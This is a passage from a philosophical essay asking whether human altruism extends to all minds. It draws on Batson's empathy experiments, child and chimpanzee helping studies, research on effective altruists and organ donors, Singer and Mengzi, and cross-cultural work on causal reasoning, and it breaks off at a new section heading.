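# Whether Human Altruism Extends to All Minds, and What Could Ground It

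## What it would mean for all minds to share an altruism

In philosophy, altruism usually means concern for another's good for their own sake. Humans show it towards their children and friends and sometimes towards strangers, partly because of how evolution and upbringing shaped human psychology. Ethicists have long asked whether this concern belongs only to creatures with that psychology, or whether every mind capable of reasoning would or should share it. Anyone who thinks it extends beyond humans needs to identify something other minds share with humans and show how concern for others follows from it.

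A man is slumped on a bench in a railway station. He is off-putting to look at and seems to be in pain. A woman on her way to a train notices him, thinks she ought to ask whether he needs help, and stops, although this will make her late. Near her is a hypothetical non-human reasoner that understands everything about the case. It can identify the injury, work out how the pain will develop over the next hour, list what would relieve it, and predict that the woman will stop and why. It wishes the man no harm and could help him without any loss to itself, but it does nothing because nothing it knows inclines it to act.

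The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, which discusses a stranger much like this one, doubts that a desire to help explains much even in the human case. On its account, the woman acts because she sees that the man is in need and judges that she therefore ought to offer help. If so, the reasoner lacks a judgement rather than a desire. But then it is doubtful that the reasoner understands everything, because "his pain is a reason to help him" would be one more truth about the case, which it has missed. Writers in the tradition of David Hume and Adam Smith, who give sympathy the central place in moral life, would say the fault is a missing feeling, much as they might fault someone who feels no grief when a parent dies. Or there may be no fault at all. The reasoner would then differ from the woman as an animal with no taste for sugar differs from one that likes it, and her concern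 would be a feature of her kind rather than of minds in general. Stipulating that the reasoner understands "everything" cannot decide the matter, since the parties disagree about whether everything includes truths about what there is reason to do.

### Psychological, biological and normative altruism

Psychological altruism is the motive of wanting another's good for that other's sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains "for that other's sake" through the idea of an ultimate desire. Someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire is instrumental because she has it only for what it will get her. An ultimate desire does not arise from another desire in this way. Psychological egoists hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested, while their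 opponents hold that people sometimes ultimately want someone else to be well. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence on this dispute.

Both sides could be wrong, because some motives are neither egoistic nor altruistic. Someone seeking revenge wants to harm another person, and a person can want a great painting to survive, or want to do her duty, without wanting anything for herself or anyone else. A mind that cared only about proving theorems would be neither an egoist nor an altruist. So showing that a mind is unselfish does not show that it cares about anyone.

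Writers also disagree about whether an altruistic act must involve a loss to the agent. *Altruism as a Thick Concept* (Schefczyk and Peacock, 2010) requires that the agent reasonably expect a net loss, leaving aside any pleasure she takes in helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism has no such requirement. In its example, a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket acts from pure altruism when he calls the box office so that someone else can have it, though he gives up nothing. The looser usage suits a question about all minds better, because what an agent loses by helping depends on its circumstances as much as on its motives, and some agents, like the reasoner in the station, could help without losing anything.

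Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive fitness (roughly, how many descendants it will have) and raises another's, whatever the motive. Behavioural economists use a similar notion but measure losses and gains in utility or money. Schefczyk and Peacock object to the economists' version with the case of a passenger who forgets a cherished book on a bus, where a stranger picks it up, takes it home and enjoys it. The passenger's loss benefits the stranger, but it would be odd to call forgetting the book altruistic.

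Normative altruism is the claim that a mind has reason to give weight to the good of others for their sake. A stronger version is that reason or morality requires it to do so.

None of these entails another. An organism with no beliefs or desires can be a biological altruist, as the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out. A mother who wants her child to flourish for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist, but her help typically increases her own fitness, so a biologist would not count it as altruism. Nor does an altruistic motive guarantee a good reason to act on it. A man may help a war criminal escape prosecution purely out of concern for the fugitive, and whether he had good reason to do so remains open. Conversely, if the reasoner in the station has a reason to help, it has that reason without any desire to help. Biological altruism and reasons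 to help can also occur separately. A microbe whose death benefits its neighbours has no reasons at all, while telling a stranger the time, which most people think they have some reason to do, leaves nobody with fewer descendants. An account of how natural selection produced kindness therefore does not answer the question about reasons.

### Altruism as a thick concept

Some words both describe and evaluate. Calling an act cruel, for example, describes it and also condemns it. The term "thick" for such concepts comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Schefczyk and Peacock argue that "altruism" is one of them. A speaker who calls a war criminal's helper an altruist suggests, in many settings, that she finds his help morally acceptable. If she says she meant only to describe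 his motives, her listeners may fairly reply that she chose the wrong word. The word carries this approval partly because the French philosopher Auguste Comte coined it for a moral ideal of living for others.

Schefczyk and Peacock finally favour a definition with a psychological part and a moral part. The agent must aim to benefit another at her own expense, with good reason to expect both the benefit and the cost, and the act must be permissible but not obligatory. They exclude obligatory acts because of cases such as a man who honours a contract that has become unprofitable, although he could break it with impunity. He bears a cost and his partner gains, but he is only giving what he owes. They do not require the act to be praiseworthy. A novelist who is always helping people, and so never finishes a book that would have done more good, is still an altruist on their view, even if a utilitarian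 would prefer that he had finished the book.

If "altruistic" applies only to acts that reason or morality doesn't require, as it plausibly does in ordinary speech, then the answer to "is every mind obliged to be altruistic?" is no by definition. And if the word already implies approval, "every mind ought to be altruistic" sounds better supported than it is. We can avoid both problems by using "altruism" for a motive and "normative altruism" for the separate claim that there is reason to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism takes much the same approach and allows that an altruistically motivated act may be neither justified nor praiseworthy.

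### What "all minds" covers

The word "all" can take in more or fewer minds, and each widening makes the claim easier to refute.

| Minds covered | What it would take for all of them to care | A case that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| All human populations | Every population contains people who care about others for their sake | One population with no such people |
| All human individuals | Every person cares about someone else in this way | One person who cares about nobody |
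| All evolved social minds | So does every mind that natural selection fitted for life in groups | A social animal that cooperates without caring |
| All rational minds | So does anything that forms beliefs on evidence and chooses means to its ends | The reasoner in the station, if there could be such a thing |
| All possible minds | So does anything that would count as a mind | A conceivable mind with beliefs and no goals |

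A trait is usually called "panhuman" if it is present in all human populations, even if some individuals lack it. In the mailing-list post *Re: QUES: CFAI*, Yudkowsky (2002) uses the idea in a proposal for artificial intelligence whose morality would not depend on who programmed it. The system would reason back from the ethics of particular people to a model of altruism based on panhuman characteristics. He includes empathy, putting oneself in another's shoes, among these characteristics but says he is not arguing for any specific set. Even if the proposal succeeded, it would cover only humans, and a mind without the panhuman traits would have no evident stake in the result.

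The categories in the table do not all fit inside one another. A newborn baby is a human individual, and a sheep is an evolved social animal, but it is debatable whether either uses evidence to choose means to its ends. An argument addressed to rational minds may therefore leave out some creatures that a claim about social animals includes. The categories also call for different kinds of evidence. Anthropologists, psychologists and zoologists can observe humans and other animals, but nobody can survey every possible rational mind, so claims about all of them have to rest on argument.

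The claim that all minds share an altruism can also be read in three ways. "All minds do care" describes their actual motives, and one indifferent mind refutes it. "All minds would care after ideal reflection" is compatible with any amount of indifference now. It predicts that each mind would come to care if it had full information, made no mistakes and had long enough to think. Its plausibility depends on what counts as ideal. If ideal reflection includes dwelling sympathetically on how others feel, altruism is already built into the procedure. If it includes only accuracy and consistency, it is far from obvious that every mind would converge on caring. "All minds have reason to care" could be true even if no mind ever did, just as a man can have reason to see a doctor without ever admitting it.

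The claims about reflection and about reasons are nearly equivalent on theories that explain a person's reasons by what she would want if she were fully informed. On other theories, one claim can be true without the other. Long reflection might make a mind care through a process unrelated to reasons, just as hearing a tune often enough can make a listener fond of it.

### Who owes concern and to whom

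A moral agent is a being that can owe concern to others, and a moral patient is a being that others can owe concern to. The woman in the station is both. An infant is a patient but not yet an agent. The reasoner could turn out to be an agent but not a patient, if it can act on reasons but has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* draws a similar line by separating the question of how to keep machines from harming humans and other morally relevant beings from the question of whether machines have moral status themselves.

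A search for a shared attribute has to distinguish owing concern from being owed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism observes that self-interest seems to need no justification, while concern for others seems to need a bridge, and it mentions as one candidate that others are like oneself in important respects. But an attribute that equips a being to owe concern may be the wrong one for being owed it. The ability to weigh reasons looks relevant to whether someone can have duties, but much less relevant to whether her broken leg matters. If likeness in reasoning were the only basis for concern, reasoners would owe concern to one another but not to infants. The capacity to suffer has the opposite difficulty, since it picks out beings who can be hurt without showing why a mind that cannot be hurt should care about them. A full argument needs to explain how an attribute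 of the one who cares is connected to an attribute of the one cared about, because the two are easy to confuse.

### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

Suppose that I have a reason to telephone a friend because the call would make her happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses this example to separate two kinds of reason that an outsider could easily take for one. The underlying principle might be:

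*For any person p and act A, if A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.*

That she is my friend is then incidental, and I would have just as much reason to ring a stranger whom the call would please as much. The reason is agent-neutral: anyone has it, and its statement makes no reference to whose interest is at stake. Alternatively the principle might be:

*For any person p and act A, if A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.*

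Here the condition refers back to p, the person who has the reason. This makes the reason agent-relative, so a passer-by who could also make my friend happy need not share it. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he called agent-relative reasons subjective and agent-neutral ones objective. Derek Parfit later supplied the present names. Nagel's version assumes that every reason falls under a general principle. Moral particularists deny this, because they think the same consideration can count in one setting and not in another. Philip Pettit avoids the assumption by asking only whether a full statement of the reason has to refer back to the person who has it.

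An agent-relative reason need not be selfish. "It would benefit my child" is agent-relative, just as "it would benefit me" is, but a parent who acts on it may be wholly devoted to the child. All minds might therefore share an altruism that gives each of them reason to care about its own friends and offspring, but no reason to help the man on the bench if he is a stranger. For his pain to give the non-human reasoner a reason simply because it is pain, the reason has to be agent-neutral.

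### Four tests for a candidate attribute

Philosophers have proposed several features as a shared basis for concern for others, including causal reasoning, concern for one's own future, agency, the capacity to suffer, and dependence on a social group. Four questions apply to each feature.

1. Do all humans have it? If some humans lack the attribute and care about others anyway, human altruism must rest at least partly on something else.
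2. Do all minds have it? A feature of evolved animals, however deep, will not carry an argument to minds with a different origin.
3. Does concern for others follow from it? The steps from having the attribute to caring, or to having reason to care, need to hold without a premise that only someone who already cares would grant.
4. Would the conclusion move the mind that accepts it? A sound proof that one ought to help might still leave a mind exactly as inclined to help as before.

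It is hard for one attribute to satisfy all of these conditions. Having beliefs is about as universal among minds as any attribute could be, but it doesn't imply concern for anybody. Compassion already includes concern, but there is little reason to suppose that every mind is compassionate. A successful candidate would have to be an attribute that every mind has and that implies concern.

Whether a moral judgement motivates action is a separate question. Humans often say "I don't want to do this, but I think I ought to", and then do it, so in humans a judgement can lead to action without any prior liking for the task. This may be true of any mind that makes moral judgements, or only of human minds. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* allows that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking,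 to the extent that ethics is a matter of cognition, but leaves it to the designers to specify the machine's original motivations. This separation of moral thinking from motivation fits well with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, a mind could follow an argument for altruism, find no error in it, and still not act on it.

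## How concern for others works in humans

Before the woman in the station helps the man on the bench, she probably goes through several steps. She notices that something is wrong with him and imagines how it feels to be in pain. She feels sorry for him and wants his pain to stop. If she wants this more than she wants to catch her train, she goes over to him. Psychologists have studied this sequence in detail, and each step can occur without the next. People also help out of habit or because they think they ought to.

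Noticing a need is not enough to make someone help. *The emergence of human prosociality* (2014), a review of research on children and apes, gives the example of someone who recognises that a homeless man needs money but may still not give him any. The non-human reasoner in the station also recognises the need but goes no further.

Imagining another person's experience can increase empathy and willingness to help. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Stotland had people observe someone undergoing what they believed was a painful medical procedure. Those he told to imagine how the patient felt reported more empathy and showed more physiological arousal than those he told to watch the patient's movements. In a later study, Dovidio and colleagues had people take a young woman's perspective on one of two quite different problems she faced. They became more likely to help her, but only with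 that problem. A good mood or a general wish to look kind would probably have made them more likely to help with either one.

### Sharing a feeling and caring about the person who has it

Newborn babies cry when they hear another baby crying, but not when they hear recordings of their own cries or other equally loud sounds. This is emotional contagion, in which one individual picks up another's feeling, and it also occurs in great apes and several other social species. It does not require any concern for the other baby. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, someone who catches a feeling without realising that it came from another person will treat it as her own and try to get rid of it, perhaps by leaving. She can be concerned for the other person only if she understands that the distress is theirs.

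Understanding how someone feels may not be enough for concern, since a sadist can grasp exactly how his victim feels and enjoy it. Concern also doesn't require sharing the other person's feeling. A doctor can feel compassion for a cheerful patient who does not yet know how ill he is. The social psychologist Daniel Batson uses "empathy" for an emotional response directed at the other person, which includes feeling sympathetic, tender and warm. Others more clearly call this empathic concern. Batson contrasts it with personal distress, which covers more self-directed feelings such as alarm and anxiety. Someone who sees an accident may feel both, so if she helps, her behaviour alone often won't reveal which one led her to do so.

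### The Elaine experiment

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern makes people want the other person's good for its own sake. Many studies have found that people who feel empathic concern help more, but this is consistent with egoism. Perhaps feeling for someone who is suffering is unpleasant, and people help to end that unpleasantness. Batson saw that a person with this motive could also satisfy it by walking away.

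In an experiment that Daniel Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. The video was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She appeared to find the shocks very uncomfortable, and after the second trial she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter then asked each student whether they would take Elaine's place.

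Batson's team varied how easily the students could leave and how similar Elaine seemed to them. Some students would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, while others could leave at once. The students also read a questionnaire about values and interests, supposedly filled in by Elaine. For some, her answers closely matched the ones they had given several weeks before, and for others they were very different. Earlier research had suggested that people feel more for those who resemble them, so the matching answers were meant to raise empathy.

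| Condition | Prediction if people help to end their own discomfort | Prediction if empathic concern is altruistic | Helping observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard escape, low empathy | High | High | High |
| Hard escape, high empathy | High | High | High |
| Easy escape, low empathy | Low | Low | Low |
| Easy escape, high empathy | Low | High | High |

The predictions differ only in the last row. Someone who feels for Elaine but only wants to stop feeling bad can leave, which is easier than taking the shocks for her. But leaving doesn't help someone who wants Elaine's suffering to stop, because the shocks will continue.

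The team found the same pattern when they made escape easy in a different way and when they used a different kind of need. But in one study they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who reported a good deal of empathy helped much less when they could easily leave. This is compatible with Batson's hypothesis, since fear of pain can outweigh a genuine desire to help, but it suggests that the desire was not very strong.

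### Egoist replies to the experiments

Discomfort at someone's suffering can continue after leaving the room. A man who walked away from his mother when she was in grave distress would expect to keep thinking about her, and perhaps the students who felt for Elaine expected something similar. If so, they had no easy escape, and egoism also predicts that they would help. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people thought it would be to put the sufferer out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with helping when people thought this would be fairly easy.

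People might also help because they fear what others will think of them. In a 1986 study by Batson's group, students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet Arnold and then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would know if they refused, while others knew that Janet and the experimenter would find out. In both conditions, students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that secrecy would not reassure a student who believed that God was watching and punished the unhelpful. Nobody has systematically tested the egoistic explanation that people help to avoid divine punishment.

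A more radical objection is that people who feel empathy stop distinguishing themselves from the sufferer, so that in helping her they are helping themselves. In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues reported three studies in which a sense of oneness, rather than empathy, seemed to lead people to help. They measured oneness by asking people to choose which of several pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best represented the relationship, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. But a woman can choose heavily overlapping circles for herself and her sister without believing that they are the same person, and only that belief would make her help self-interested. Batson and his colleagues also criticised the methods of these studies, and in two experiments they designed to avoid the problems, empathy again had a clear effect on helping.

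Some explanations are neither egoistic nor altruistic. A student might ultimately want to follow a norm of helping people in trouble, or might help out of a habit built by past rewards. Researchers have barely tested these explanations against altruism. Most of the early experiments were small, but a 2018 study with 680 online participants strongly supported the link between empathy and helping. Batson's egoist critics can accept that link, however. The experiments make it unlikely that people help only to relieve their own discomfort or protect their reputations. Altruism explains the results well, though other explanations remain possible.

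### Helping in children and chimpanzees

Children start helping before anyone could have taught them much about morality. Warneken and Tomasello's *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees* describes experiments in which an adult drops something and tries but fails to reach it. From about 14 months, infants will pick it up and hand it back. To check that they were not just fetching things for fun, the experimenters compared this with cases in which the adult threw the object down on purpose. Infants help without praise or encouragement, and will leave an enjoyable game or get past obstacles to do so. Offering a reward did not make them help more, and in one study, 20-month-olds who had received rewards helped less after the rewards stopped.

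*The emergence of human prosociality* reports a study that measured two-year-olds' arousal by how much their pupils dilated. The results suggested that the children mainly wanted to see a person who needed help get it, whether or not they gave it themselves. This is some evidence against the idea that they help for credit or because they enjoy the task. Earlier rewards may still have given them the habit of helping, and experiments on toddlers have not controlled for selfish motives as carefully as Batson's did.

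Chimpanzees help in some of the same situations. They fetch out-of-reach objects for humans, and in one experiment they released a latch so that another chimpanzee could get through a door to food. They released it more often when the other chimpanzee was trying that door than when it was trying a different door or was absent. Researchers disagree about the motive, since a chimpanzee might release the latch because it finds the latch interesting or because the other's begging is annoying.

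Chimpanzees show limited generosity with food. In several experiments, a chimpanzee could pull in food for itself alone or, with no extra effort, food for itself and a neighbour. The chimpanzees showed no preference. Children of 25 months more often chose to feed both when an adult had said she wanted the food, but 18-month-olds chose at random. Chimpanzee mothers seldom offer food to their infants, and what they do offer is nearly always shells, husks or peelings. Two chimpanzees can work together to pull in a board with food on it, but they tend to stop cooperating if the food is in a pile that the dominant one can take.

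Chimpanzees also don't seem to tell others things to help them. When they point for humans, they are nearly always trying to get something for themselves, and in two studies over 95 per cent of the communications of language-trained apes were requests. Human infants of 12 months, by contrast, will point to show an adult where a missing object is.

Researchers still dispute whether chimpanzees are as indifferent to whether others get food as the pulling experiments suggest, and other procedures or primate species may give different results. But helping others reach a goal, sharing with them and informing them seem to be at least partly separate tendencies. If humans' closest living relatives have only some of these tendencies, we should be cautious about expecting all of them in minds that share no ancestry with us.

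### Favouring kin and group

Humans, too, care more about some people than others. The Elaine experiment relied on this by making Elaine seem similar to the students to raise their empathy. Children also favour some people when they share. At about three, they share more with those who have shared with others. Slightly older children are more willing to give something up for a friend than for a stranger, and from the age of eight they give more to members of their own group, even when they are anonymous.

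Adults feel empathy more easily for relatives and friends than for strangers. They respond more strongly to one identified victim than to many unnamed ones, and their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people affected. Some think it wrong to help distant strangers instead of someone close. Critics of empathy, such as the psychologist Paul Bloom, conclude that people who want to be impartial should rely on reasoning instead.

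### Organ donors and effective altruists

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this view on people who help strangers to an unusual degree. The study compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, usually a kidney, and 119 who identified as effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to find where donations will do the most good, with 176 people from the general population. On average, the effective altruists reported giving away 15.6 per cent of their income, the organ donors 10.5 per cent and the comparison group 3.7 per cent. Both groups of altruists also volunteered more. Their differences from the comparison group in money and time given ranged from 0.58 to 1.01 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered medium to large.

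Participants answered questionnaires about empathic concern, awareness of their own emotions and psychopathic traits, and tried to identify the emotions in written statements. To measure reasoning, the researchers asked how much participants enjoyed difficult thinking and gave them problems with tempting wrong answers. The organ donors had more empathic concern than the comparison group, while the effective altruists did better on the reasoning problems. The donors did worse on one set of problems but better on another, so their greater concern did not come with consistently weaker reasoning.

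In all three groups, the more empathic participants had more impartial attitudes. If empathy made people partial, they should have been less interested in helping distant strangers. Among the effective altruists and organ donors, participants with more empathy or better reasoning ability were also more likely to choose the more effective charity in a donation task. But effective altruists who scored higher on reasoning reported giving away less of their income and volunteering less. In the comparison group, better reasoning was associated with a greater interest in effectiveness only among people high in empathy.

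*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025), by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, reports the moral values of the same participants. Both groups of altruists had more concern than the comparison group for outsiders, stigmatised people and even villains. The organ donors cared no less about friends and family than the comparison group did, but the effective altruists expressed less concern for them than either other group. The effective altruists were also more willing to accept harm to a few people to benefit many, scoring 0.96 standard deviations above the comparison group and 1.18 above the organ donors. Participants who valued family loyalty tended to have lower levels of impartial altruism. Valuing loyalty to wider groups went with higher levels, which the researchers had not expected.

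In the donation task, effective altruists who agreed more strongly that everyone's good matters equally were no more likely to act on that principle by choosing the better charity, but those whose concern covered a wider range of people and other beings were more likely to choose it. One choice in 16 led to a real one-dollar donation.

These studies are correlational, and 65 donors are too few to reveal small effects. The effective altruists volunteered for the research and reported their own gifts. They found it harder than the comparison group to identify emotions, but their empathic concern was not significantly lower. The findings are therefore consistent with reasoning redirecting existing concern, but they provide little evidence on whether reasoning could create concern in a mind that had none.

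### Singer's expanding circle

Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) explains how reasoning might redirect concern in this way. The title recalls the historian W. E. H. Lecky's description of a circle that takes in first the family, then a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. On Singer's account, humans began with evolved tendencies to help their kin and those who returned favours. Once they could talk, they could ask one another for reasons.

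Suppose a woman takes nuts that others in her tribe have gathered but lets nobody take hers. If she defends this by saying it benefits her, the others have no reason to accept it. If she says she deserves more because she is a great warrior, she must allow the same share to anyone who fights as well, and take less herself if her skill declines. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator whose end is out of sight. The people who first learned to count had no idea that counting would lead to square roots, and people who began by justifying themselves to their neighbours may find that they have to give equal weight to everyone's interests.

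It is harder to see why they must go that far, since the warrior's rule treats like cases alike without giving everyone's interests equal weight. Singer replies that if such a rule is only a preference, the group should weigh it against everyone else's preferences. If its defender claims that it is true whatever anyone prefers, she has to believe in moral facts of a kind Singer finds mysterious. In a 2011 preface he said he had become more open to objective moral truth, which weakens the second part of this reply.

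Singer expected rational, social beings "in some remote galaxy" to move towards impartiality too. His argument requires them to be social, because a being that never had to justify itself to anyone might not take the first step towards impartiality. He also distinguishes the ethics a group could rationally adopt from what it is rational for an individual to do.

### Mengzi and the Golden Rule

*Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs. Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) compares two ways of coming to care about distant people. One begins with self-concern. I ask how I would want people to treat me if I were in a stranger's situation and, following the Golden Rule, I treat her that way. The other, which Schwitzgebel takes from the fourth-century BCE Chinese philosopher Mengzi, begins with concern for someone close. I want my sister to be safe, I see that the stranger is like her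 in the relevant respects, and so I want the stranger to be safe too.

Mengzi thought that everyone has some concern for others from the start. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not because he hoped to win favour with the parents. King Xuan of Qi, a brutal ruler, had once spared an ox from sacrifice because he could not bear its frightened look. Mengzi told him that a man who could pity an ox could care for his people. But the king's pity had not yet extended to the sheep he ordered sacrificed in the ox's place.

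Schwitzgebel thinks Mengzi's method is often simpler than the Golden Rule. If you love cherry pie and your guest hates it, the Golden Rule works only if you imagine wanting what she wants, and you might as well find out what she likes. He also cites an experiment in which online participants read one of 90 arguments for giving to charity and could then donate from a $10 bonus. They gave an average of $3.86 after the six arguments that extended concern from near to far, compared with $3.38 after the others. Eight arguments that relied on perspective-taking did no better than the rest. But the researchers had not planned the near-to-far comparison, so it is only suggestive.

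Schwitzgebel acknowledges the Mengzi scholar Bryan Van Norden's point that a person who only wanted to be consistent could achieve that by caring less about those close to them, instead of more about others. Most people would presumably not do this, because they go on loving their families. But a mind that cared about nobody would already be consistent, so wanting consistency would not lead it to care about anyone.

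### Steps that a non-human mind might lack

Several parts of the human process depend on capacities or motives that a mind with a different origin might not have.

- Noticing need takes knowledge of what is good and bad for others. A capable reasoner could have this without any feeling about it.
- When humans take another's perspective, they can draw on their own experience of pain and fear. A mind that had never felt either might predict the man's behaviour just as well and be unmoved.
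- Empathic concern is an emotion. A non-human mind might have no emotions, or it might enjoy others' suffering.
- The motive to help often comes from empathic concern in humans. Without that feeling, it would have to come from somewhere else, such as a moral judgement that could motivate by itself.
- Acting on the motive requires it to be stronger than its competitors. A mind with a slight concern for others and much stronger goals of its own might never help anyone.
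- Extending concern requires something to extend. Mengzi's method needs a mind that already cares about someone, and the Golden Rule needs one that wants things for itself and accepts the rule. Singer's argument needs one that has to justify itself to others.

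## Whether the proposed attributes are found in all humans

Mengzi thought that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm. He was speaking about all humans, but he had met people from only a few Chinese states. Modern psychologists have often drawn equally broad conclusions from students at their own universities. What humans have in common matters for whether altruism extends to all minds because humans are the easiest minds to check. If some human populations lack an attribute, it cannot explain an altruism that all populations share, and it is not common to every mind.

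### How researchers test a panhuman claim

To test whether an attribute is found in all humans, researchers first describe it in terms that don't presuppose one society's customs. For example, they might describe it as "judging accidental harm less harshly" rather than "accepting a plea of accident in court", which would exclude people who have no courts. They then give the same task, in translation, to people in societies that differ as much as possible in size and way of life. It helps if the societies have had little contact with one another. People in Berlin and Buenos Aires may agree about punishment because their legal systems share origins. This is one reason Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, worked mostly with small communities of foragers, herders and gardeners.

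Finding an attribute in ten populations makes it more likely that all humans have it, but doesn't prove it. The claim is also hard to refute, because it is hard to show that a population lacks the attribute. People may do badly at a task because they misunderstood it or found the question rude, and a sample may be too small to show a real effect. Evidence about children helps because, if children in several unconnected societies acquire an ability at about the same age, it is less likely that each society invented and taught it separately.

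### The sampling objection

*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) argues that psychologists have mostly skipped this work. It cites an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Western industrialised countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population, supplied 96 per cent of the research subjects, and the United States alone supplied 68 per cent. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples were made up entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. The paper calls people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies WEIRD. The students who watched Elaine receive what they took to be electric shocks belonged to this group.

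A narrow sample can mislead researchers when they lack good evidence that the attribute varies little and the people sampled are not near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues think both are usually the case. They reviewed comparative research on subjects from visual perception to fairness and found that WEIRD people were often outliers. People differ even in how they see a simple optical illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. In the 1960s, a team of anthropologists and psychologists tested people in 16 societies and found that how much the lines had to be adjusted to look equal varied by society.

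The objection removes support for many claims about all humans but does not show that they are false. Henrich and his co-authors expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology, though they doubt that anyone can yet say which parts.

### Having a capacity and using it

In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) examined anthropologists' reports that people in some non-Western societies ignore whether a wrong was deliberate. They found that people in Madagascar consider intention when they reason about wrongs other than incest, and understand its relevance even to incest. The Malagasy response to incest nevertheless seems to support the reports, because people expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple did not know they were related. Innocent people suffer the punishment, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch conclude that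 Malagasy people are thinking both about who is to blame and about what incest means for society, and that the second troubles them much more.

An observer who saw only the response to incest would have mistaken a difference in when people consider intentions for a difference in whether they can read them. People have a capacity if they can do something when the occasion calls for it, and custom may determine which occasions do. All human populations could therefore have the same ability to read intentions and still disagree about when intentions matter.

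This distinction can make a universal claim too easy to defend, since someone could explain away any apparent absence by saying that people have the capacity but choose not to use it. To support that reply, a researcher has to find the same people using the capacity in another situation, as Astuti and Bloch did. How much people use a capacity also matters. If everyone could imagine a stranger's pain but in some societies almost nobody did, the capacity would be found in all humans but would explain very little helping.

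### Causal reasoning

When adults see one shape slide up to another and stop just as the second moves off, they usually have the impression that the first made the second move. The psychologist Albert Michotte studied this launching effect in the 1940s and found that it disappears if there is a short pause before the second shape moves. In 1987 Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble tested whether infants of about six months notice the difference. They repeatedly showed each infant a film of either a launch or a version with a pause until the infant lost interest, then played the film backwards. Reversing either film changes the direction and order of the movements, but only reversing the launch also swaps cause and effect. The infants who had watched the launch regained more interest than the others.

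Six-month-old infants have had little chance to learn a theory of causes from their parents. But seeing that one thing pushed another is much simpler than causal reasoning, which means working out what would happen if something were changed. The infants studied also all came from one Western country.

Experiments with older children come closer. In one design, a machine switches on when certain blocks are placed on it, and children have to work out which ones from a few demonstrations. Wente and colleagues reported in 2019 that low-income Peruvian four- and five-year-olds did about as well on a task of this kind as middle-class American children. They learned which blocks worked and picked up more general rules, such as whether two blocks were required at once. Low-income American children differed somewhat from the other groups, so the results did not divide by nationality.

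Two countries are still a small sample. Henrich and colleagues left practices found everywhere, such as making fire and cooking, out of their review because one cannot tell from a shared practice which psychological process lies behind it. These practices would be hard to carry out without some grasp of causes, but someone can follow a recipe faithfully without knowing which steps matter.

The best-known evidence of cultural difference comes from Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng, who in 1994 compared American and Chinese explanations of the same events. They showed students cartoons of one fish swimming near a group of others. The Americans were more likely to explain that fish's movements by something about the fish itself, while the Chinese students gave more weight to the group. Cartoons of inanimate objects did not produce this difference. Morris and Peng also compared newspaper reports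 of two mass shootings in the United States. Reporters writing in English focused more on the killers' characters, and those writing in Chinese more on their circumstances. In a survey about the shootings, Chinese respondents were more inclined to think the murders might not have happened if the killer's situation had been different.

To answer that last question, people in both groups had to imagine a changed situation and work out what would have followed, which is what causal reasoning involves. The groups disagreed about which changes would have made a difference. Morris and Peng's results are good evidence that Americans and Chinese have different beliefs about why people act as they do, and perhaps different habits of attention, but they are no evidence that either group lacks the capacity for causal reasoning.

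E. E. Evans-Pritchard's *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) describes a central African people who attributed most misfortunes to witchcraft. Sometimes an old granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade. The Azande knew that termites had eaten through the supports and that the people were there to escape the heat. They used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell while those people were under it, which a European would have put down to bad luck. A man who had lied or committed adultery could not blame a witch. To consult their main oracle, the Azande gave poison to a chicken and took its death or survival as the answer. They then checked the answer with a second chicken, reversing the question so that the second had to live if the first had died. This check would make no sense to someone who did not grasp cause and effect. The Azande reasoned about witchcraft in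 familiar ways, even though it does not exist.

### Reading intentions

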